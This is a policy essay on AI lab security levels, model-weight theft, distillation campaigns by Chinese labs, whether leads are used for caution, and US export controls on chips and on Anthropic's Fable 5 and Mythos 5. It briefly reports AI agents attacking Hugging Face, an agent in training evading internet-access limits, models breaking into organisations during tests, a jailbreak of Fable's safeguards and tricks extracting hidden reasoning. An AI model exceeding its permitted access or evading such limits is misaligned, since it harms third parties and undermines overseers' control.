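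### How well protected the companies are

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. A Reuters account carried by Daily Sabah attributed the rating to security assessments and two unnamed people. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately commented.

Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, gave the same assessment under her own name. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes her as telling the newspaper, "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3." Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

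According to Gupta, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. The admission is good evidence, because a company has little reason to invent such a weakness. Anthropic's further claim that no leading developer had reached the necessary level of security deserves more caution, because it makes Anthropic's position look normal and the company can't see all of its competitors' defences. After the Financial Times report, Anthropic said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights.

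SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so a company that can keep out criminal gangs but not a skilled employee has only part of what SL3 requires. Thiergart estimated in *Security* that most frontier laboratories were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. That was her own guess, but it is close to the ratings reported 19 months later.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both published safety frameworks in which they promise stronger security for more dangerous models, and Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels as targets. Outsiders can learn from a target how much protection a company thinks it needs, but not whether the company has it. The press accounts of the December report gave no rating for Google DeepMind.

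The same week, American officials said that discoveries by leading AI companies threatened some of the encryption that protects banks, communications and government secrets, though they did not consider the danger immediate or widespread. If a model can help break encryption, foreign intelligence agencies have a reason to steal it.

### Known thefts

The best-documented case involves Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. According to prosecutors, he copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres into a notes application on his work laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He was also working with Chinese technology companies at the time, and a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

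Ding took designs for the machinery that trains models, not the weights of a model. His job gave him access, so he didn't need to break in. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce monitoring for unusual behaviour and rules against copying text between applications, both of which address this kind of theft directly.

In July 2024 The New York Times revealed that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models, so the case illustrates how conversations can leak even when the weights stay safe. OpenAI had told its staff and its board, but not the public or the FBI. It believed that the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and no customer data had been lost.

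Few thefts of model weights are publicly known. In 2024 RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irretrievably. It cited reports on Meta's first Llama model, which appeared online in 2023, and on a model from the French company Mistral. Meta had given Llama to approved researchers and Mistral had given its model to a customer, so neither leak required a foreign state to break through a company's security.

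This short list is weak evidence that states have failed. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the attacks they know of by well-resourced states never become public. A 2017 RAND study of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker, found that the flaws were publicly disclosed an average of 6.9 years after an attacker discovered them. A state that used such a flaw to copy a model in 2024 might keep the theft hidden into the 2030s. But hidden thefts can't be assumed either, and Coxon offered no evidence for his claim that China has spies inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

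Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, sought better information in letters dated 30 September 2026 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights illegally, and what the companies were doing to prevent it. Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy had immediately responded.

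Full answers would help show whether a company that reports few attacks faces few or fails to detect them. If five similar companies reported 3, 5, 4, 60 and 2 attempts in a year, the one with 60 might be the most attractive target, or it might have the best detection. Investigators would need to compare the companies' monitoring before drawing a conclusion.

### What the highest level would require

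The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach the highest security level, SL5, before they urgently need it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is a first draft of the requirements. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, so that by 2028 or 2029 a company could have SL5 running within six months of choosing it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the goal as three to six months.

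Researchers would work on a network with no outside connection. Within it, the weights would be kept in separate enclaves, each inside a single building, where only tested and approved code could run. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent anyone from sending the weights out quickly even if every other defence failed. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks. This might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres, unless developers could do it with, for example, one delivery of disks a day.

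The buildings would follow American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, with shielding against the faint radio signals that computers give off. Employees would need the highest of five levels of vetting to enter the protected areas unescorted, and would have to work in pairs. AI chips would decrypt the weights only inside the chip, so an intruder who controlled the surrounding computer could not read them. Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial chips do not meet this standard, and they urge companies to press manufacturers now because new hardware features take years to develop.

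Some of the problems are unsolved. Companies need outside data, but nobody can reliably detect data that a sophisticated attacker has poisoned. Private vetting may not be good enough to catch a state's spies. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether any long-distance connection can be made safe from a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers. The second device would add little protection if both used an encryption standard that a rival's AI could break.

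The draft is mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, which could profit more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. This focus avoids much of the conflict between isolating a model and serving customers. In *Security*, Thiergart left open whether a company at SL5 could run its models for users at all.

OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief from Anthropic contributed to the work, though their involvement doesn't commit either company to the draft. Nevo, who worked on both RAND studies, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Rosen also thinks companies will need government help, including classified information about threats.

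### The cost to research

The measures at ISL1 and ISL2 are a small burden, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already have them. Staff begin to notice the restrictions at ISL3. At ISL4 and ISL5, the restrictions change how people work and live. A researcher might have to report a new relationship, get approval for a trip abroad, and give up any AI coding assistant that runs on another company's servers.

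Strict compartments are a particular problem for AI research because useful ideas often come from combining work in different areas. An engineer whose training run keeps failing may not know that a colleague in another compartment solved the same problem last month. Safety researchers have a similar difficulty, since under the SL5 draft those who study a model's internal calculations would have to work inside the enclaves. Outside researchers would find it even harder to get in.

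In *Security*, Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalization typical of government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much to be practical. She also considered government clearances too slow, doubted that leading engineers would move to remote data centres, and thought that companies could not replace their many foreign staff. Her task force's draft partly avoids these problems by putting its strictest controls around the weights and letting most research continue on the wider isolated network. The compromise makes sense, but it gives more people access to ideas they could take elsewhere.

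The experts behind the 2026 RAND study disagreed more about whether strong security was worth the cost than about the facts. Both sides generally accepted that states were a real threat and that strong security would be expensive. People with cybersecurity backgrounds were more likely to question soundproofing and radio shielding, which people from intelligence agencies mostly considered essential against states.

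### Evidence that would settle the question

A company could hire former intelligence officers to try to steal a harmless file protected in the same way as its weights, and have an independent auditor report the result. A successful theft would show that the defences were inadequate, but a failed attempt would show only that this team could not do it with this budget. A $10 million test would match the spending of an SL4 attacker, but no company is likely to spend the $1 billion needed to match an SL5 attacker. RAND's definition of SL5 allows for this limit on testing, since it requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop the strongest states.

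To detect leaks of its methods, a company could use canary traps, which RAND's researchers recommend at ISL4. It would give each compartment a slightly different false detail, such as an unusual setting for a training run. If one of those details turned up in a foreign laboratory's work, the company would know that the method had leaked and which compartment to investigate. A careful thief might test the setting and discard it, so the absence of these details would be only weak evidence that the method had not leaked.

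Intelligence agencies may already know whether a rival is running stolen American models, but they have good reasons not to reveal how they found out. They could still tell a congressional committee in private how many thefts they had confirmed.

The harm to research would be easier to measure. A company could introduce the ISL3 rules in half of its teams six months before the rest, then compare how long similar experiments took and how often teams repeated each other's work. It could publish the percentage difference without revealing its methods.

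## Does secrecy preserve a lead, and is a lead spent on caution?

Even if a company guards its weights and methods perfectly, competitors can train on the answers its models give to customers. They can also work out its methods independently. If either route is quick, even excellent security preserves only a short lead, which may leave little time for caution.

### Learning from the answers

In distillation, researchers call the model that learns the student and the model it copies the teacher. A lab that wants to distil a competitor's model goes through roughly these steps:

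1. It writes a large number of tasks, such as bugs to fix in a program, or gets the teacher to write them.
2. It sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see if it works.
4. It trains the student to predict each saved answer one word at a time. The penalty for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the word the teacher actually wrote. At 10% the penalty is 2.3, and at 80% it is only 0.22. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total.

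The lab can also have the teacher score answers the student writes, much as a reward model does in RLHF, and train the student to get high scores.

Written reasoning is especially valuable because it shows a student a method to imitate. Seeing only the answer to one maths problem teaches it little about the next.

Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model against its owner's terms.

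### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with its model Claude. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

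By September the numbers had grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese labs but gave no total for one of them, SenseTime. The figures cover different periods, so they are more useful for judging scale than for ranking the labs.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek** | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
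| **Moonshot** | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| **MiniMax** | Over 13 million | No total |
| **Alibaba** | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| **Zhipu (Z.ai)** | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| **Xiaomi** | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

Anthropic also claimed that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their models' work. If so, some of those customers were judging Claude when they thought they were judging a Chinese model.

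OpenAI has made similar claims. In a February memo to Congress, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs (Taipei Times, 2026). According to The News, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to disguise where their requests came from. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a July attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. It counted 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users but did not reveal how many worked, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

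Three American security agencies went further in an advisory on 8 September, which CyberScoop quotes as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek of using distillation to build its R1 model, and Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had championed the investigation, so the advisory is only partly independent of those two companies' claims.

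DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it covered the February accusation. In July, Moonshot denied creating Kimi K3 by distillation, and it declined to comment on the September advisory. China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless" (The Straits Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*). It also accused Washington of a double standard, since American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models (National Law Review, *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*).

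The accusers agree with one another and describe specific methods, which makes large-scale querying likely. But Anthropic's posts only summarise its records, so outsiders can't check them. The records also aren't enough to determine how much the labs gained. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not measure them precisely. He had no evidence that the Chinese government had directed the campaigns.

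### What a student can learn

Early research suggested that a student model learned less than it seemed to. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but more careful tests found little improvement on tasks that the training data hardly covered. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but not what it knew.

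In its R1 paper of January 2025, DeepSeek reported that a small model learned to reason much better by copying a stronger model than by practising. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model in two ways. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practised on problems and was rewarded for correct answers, brought it to 47% on a difficult American maths contest. Training the same starting model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 brought it to 72.6%. DeepSeek added that pushing beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

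Anthropic's own research on distillation, which it described only briefly, found large gains from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected. It also found that distillation could help a student model with dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about them, and that the teacher model's safeguards did not carry over. An independent lab should repeat the experiment, because the result supports tighter restrictions that Anthropic already favours.

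American officials disagree about how much distillation matters. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that it lets foreign firms release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent was less worried, saying "The Chinese distil our models, and they can never get ahead of us," according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*.

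Bessent would be right about a lab that only copied, but a lab that also does good research can use distillation to catch up cheaply and then improve the student model. Outside researchers credited Moonshot's Kimi K3 with technical innovations and found the evidence of distillation lacking (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

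### Working it out independently

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It kept the training method secret and showed users a summary instead of the raw reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on several maths and programming tests. DeepSeek published the weights, let users read the full reasoning, and explained its own training method in a paper.

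The method was fairly simple. DeepSeek gave a model problems with answers that a computer could check, and rewarded correct answers. In one experiment the model saw no worked examples of reasoning, yet its score on the maths contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. The model had learned to write longer reasoning because doing so earned more reward.

OpenAI had kept the details secret but not the general idea. It announced that it had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason, and that o1 did better when it had longer to think. Competitors therefore knew which approach to pursue and that it would work.

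It is disputed whether DeepSeek copied from OpenAI. In the peer-reviewed version of its paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that its web data contained some text written by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, couldn't rule out copying but thought other labs' replications showed that the method worked without it. Those replications are good evidence that the idea could spread without theft, even if DeepSeek did copy.

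R1 is one famous case, so we can't infer from it how long secrets usually last. It may make secrecy look weaker than it is, because outsiders notice when a competitor rediscovers a method but never hear about methods that stay secret for years.

### Hiding the reasoning and choosing the customers

OpenAI and Anthropic now try to keep their models' full reasoning from anyone who might train on it. Claude returns a summary and an encoded reference to the original. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to make Claude turn the reference back into the full reasoning. Independent researchers found similar weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and told the companies before publishing. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers could no longer make their attacks work afterwards.

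Anthropic claimed in October that its newer defences had cut distillation by 90% to 99%. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic had also turned away significant revenue and made some developers update their software. A 99% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave 1.5 million, ten times the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects, so part of the fall could come from labs hiding it better. It expects that labs will keep looking for ways around its defences and that it will have to keep responding.

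Labs that learn from one company's model can also switch to another's. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* repeats a report, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's defences had pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has published technical records to confirm it. If it is true, one company's defences mainly protect that company, and the labs keep learning from whichever leading model has the weakest defences.

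In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving companies majority-owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever those companies operated. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The ban makes it harder for a Chinese company to use a foreign subsidiary openly, but a lab willing to create fake accounts can get around it. Most of the accounts Moonshot used for forwarding appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and Anthropic believes MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models.

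Hiding the reasoning also keeps it from outside safety researchers, unless the company shows it to vetted testers, as the middle position would allow.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025, it had estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The two estimates are not directly comparable, partly because American companies had released some of the leading open models.

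More recent scores suggest that a gap remained in September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 at 45 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 44. Anthropic has accused all three companies of distilling Claude. It is hard to convert a gap in index points into a lead in months.

These comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. If an American lab has an unreleased model six months ahead of its public one, and Chinese labs have nothing similar, the true lag is six months longer than it looks. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public.

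### What a year of methods is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computation needed for a given result about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power and methods a year out of date would triple what its chips can do by stealing the methods it had missed. That would be equivalent to keeping the old methods but having three tenths of the leader's computing power. If the yearly gain were sixfold, it would be equivalent to having six tenths.

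The leader already uses the newer methods, so it still gets ten times as much out of its chips as the thief does. The theft closes the gap in methods and leaves the gap in chips. A rival that is only six months behind in methods has half as much progress to steal:

| Yearly gain from better methods | A tenth, after stealing a year of methods | A tenth, after stealing six months of methods |
|---|---|---|
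| **1.8 times** | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| **3 times** | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| **6 times** | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), put the halving time at 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. Aschenbrenner's 3.2 and Amodei's four fall within that range. A sixfold gain is just above it, though later work by Epoch researchers produced higher estimates than the 2024 study.

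An average may also overstate what a thief with few chips would gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured improvement came from methods that help more as computation grows. A rival with a tenth of the chips might therefore get less than a threefold gain from the same methods.

A company could help show how well secrecy works by keeping dated records of its discoveries and having an auditor compare them with later work elsewhere. Secrecy would be gaining the company little time if competitors published half of the methods within five months, and a lot if most were still unknown elsewhere after two years. To measure how much distillation helps, an independent lab could train identical student models on 100,000, 1 million and 10 million exchanges with a teacher model, with its developer's permission, and publish the gains. A court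 could compel a firm accused of distillation to produce its training data, but a Chinese legal specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had preferred lobbying because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

### Who spends a lead on caution?

Aschenbrenner argues for a long lead on the assumption that the leader will use some of it for safety. OpenAI did so at least once, with GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of testing and safety training. No competitor had a comparable model on the market during that time. OpenAI also needed time to turn the model into a product, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from caution.

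Anthropic has made its caution depend partly on its lead. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards the company wants for more dangerous models, used to include a promise to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. That month, Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

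A reasonable argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops while the others continue, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies. But Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, and it loses money if it decides that it does. If every company adopted the same rule and they were all close together, none would pause.

A national lead doesn't by itself let one company pause without falling behind its domestic rivals. On 7 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Suppose three American companies are level and seven months ahead of the best Chinese lab. If all three stopped for three months, they would still be four months ahead, but if one stopped alone, it would fall three months behind the other two. Keeping secrets from China can protect the country's lead,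 but the companies can use that lead for caution only if they agree to do so together or the government makes them.

OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work in 2026 without such an agreement. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. In September an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

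Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It said in a post on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

These pauses show that companies in a close race can sometimes stop. They are weaker evidence that companies use a lead to be more careful. Accidents prompted the pauses, and lawsuits, regulators and angry customers give a company reason to stop after an accident whether or not it is ahead. Most of the work also stopped for only a few weeks, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted the large training run.

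Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed a much longer delay, to buy "an extra year or two". He wanted outside evaluators at the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This may make a company more careful, but it doesn't slow anyone down by itself.

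If the Chinese lag is still about seven months, American companies that took an extra year alone would lose their lead before the year ended, assuming Chinese labs kept up their pace. But if Bessent is right that labs which copy can never overtake, those labs would also slow down once they had nothing newer to copy. American officials who say that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development therefore have less reason to fear a pause than people who think Chinese labs do strong original research. In the racing model, too, a follower that can't overtake has no reason to cut its own safety to try.

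To find out whether companies use their leads to be more cautious, an auditor could record how far ahead each company believed it was when it finished training a model, and how long it then spent on safety tests. Suppose that over 20 launches, companies that believed they were six months ahead tested for 12 weeks on average, and those that believed they were level with their competitors tested for four. That would support Aschenbrenner's premise. If both groups tested for four weeks, the companies that believed they were ahead would have used their lead for something else. The auditor would also need to check how often a company shortened its tests after a competitor announced a launch date, and how much computing power it moved from safety work to the next model.

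## What do export controls do when they reach the models themselves?

Besides relying on company security teams, a government that wants to preserve its country's lead can forbid companies to send the technology abroad without permission. The United States has restricted AI chips this way since 2022, and in June 2026 it applied the same law to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic, which had campaigned for strict controls on chips, responded by switching off the models for everyone, including Americans.

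### How the law works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and know-how that have both civilian and military uses. It gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations. A company that wants to sell something abroad goes through roughly these steps:

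1. It checks whether the regulations cover the item. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), they cover American products, anything shipped from the United States, and some foreign products made with American parts or technology.
2. It looks for the item on a control list, where each entry has a code and technical limits, such as a chip's speed.
3. It checks the destination, the buyer and the use. An unlisted item can still need a licence if, for example, a Chinese military intelligence service might get it.
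4. If it needs a licence, it applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application.

If a company in California shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer who is in the United States without the right to permanent residence, the law treats this as an export to India, even though the code never crosses a border. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

BIS can also privately tell one company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular product now needs a licence. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually comes before a new rule. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the other departments don't have to approve it either (S&P Global (2026)). This lets BIS act within hours in an emergency, but it doesn't have to show its reasons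 to anyone outside the government.

### From chips to weights

In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for selling the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading maker, designed slower versions that stayed just under the limits. BIS tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another slower chip, the H20. In 2025 BIS used "is informed" letters to restrict some of Nvidia's sales to China (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026).

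The limits use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H20's is about 2,400. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips like the H200 to China and began deciding case by case. Chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more did not qualify for case-by-case review. BIS also required independent testing in the United States and capped sales to China at half of what the maker sold to American customers.

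BIS had first extended its controls to model weights in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its AI diffusion rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a month at 40% of their top speed. Sending such weights to any country would have required a licence, and BIS would by default have refused licences for all but a short list of destinations. BIS did not think any existing model had been trained with that many operations.

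The rule exempted published weights, along with any closed model trained with less computation than the largest open one. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the controls would no longer have covered American closed models trained with less. The exemption is based on marginal risk, since China could download the stronger model anyway.

Industry groups objected to the rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. BIS formally removed the rule, including the list entry for model weights, in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

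The regulation that removed it also introduced new controls on chips. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could rent them in other countries' data centres. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers on that scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

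BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports. The Trump administration had said the diffusion rule stifled innovation, but part of the replacement rule is stricter. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the old rule exempted small orders from licensing up to a limit more than twice the new threshold.

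### Who wants chip controls, and whether they slow China

Anthropic has lobbied for tight chip controls. In 2025 it asked the government to keep and strengthen the diffusion rule's limits on chips, and in January 2026 Amodei compared selling H200 chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The controls would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in selling more chips, has lobbied against export controls. Ned Finkle, a vice president at the company, said that the diffusion rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would cover technology already found in gaming computers, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the controls make American companies lose the Chinese market and encourage China to develop its own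 chips.

Critics of the controls often cite DeepSeek. It reported using 2,048 chips to train V3, the model on which it built R1, and estimated that the final training run cost less than $6 million. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits and could sell legally in China until BIS tightened those limits. DeepSeek's success shows that the first version of the controls had a gap and that good engineers can do a lot with limited hardware, but not how well DeepSeek would have done without any such chips.

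There is better evidence that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese developers back. In its December 2025 report on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computation. This explanation is technically plausible, though DeepSeek might have reasons to blame its hardware. Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, which suggests that they can't easily get enough at home.

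Some restricted chips also get past the controls. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply them to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive led members of both parties to push for stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill. Trump then lobbied Nvidia's board, which reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned.

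Enforcement has been weak in other ways. By July BIS had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global. In November Senator Maria Cantwell asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why his department had not acted on a classified warning about Megaspeed in May (UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026)).

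The controls therefore probably make Chinese AI more expensive and limit the scale at which its developers can build, but Chinese models have still stayed within about seven months of the American frontier. Chinese developers might be further behind if BIS enforced the controls better, or closer without them.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defending their systems, much as the earlier Mythos Preview had been.

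Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic later confirmed that the government had acted after learning of the Amazon report. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had personally raised concerns with the White House. Asked about this in July, Kessler neither confirmed nor denied it, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

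At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, in the United States or abroad. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide that day.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read particular code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no frontier developer could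 release anything new.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a very different account, saying that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. He also said the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyber weapon. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic had turned down requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how dangerous the jailbreak was.

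Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. But it said every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, blocking foreign access to Fable did not deny China that ability, because a Chinese company already offered a model that had it. Anthropic ran these tests itself, though, and they don't rule out that a similar trick could have unlocked something worse. The company said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

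The order also interrupted safety work. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Security teams that had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own software had to stop, while attackers could still use other models.

### How the government lifted it

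On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable remained under the original order until 30 June, when he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic brought Fable back the next day.

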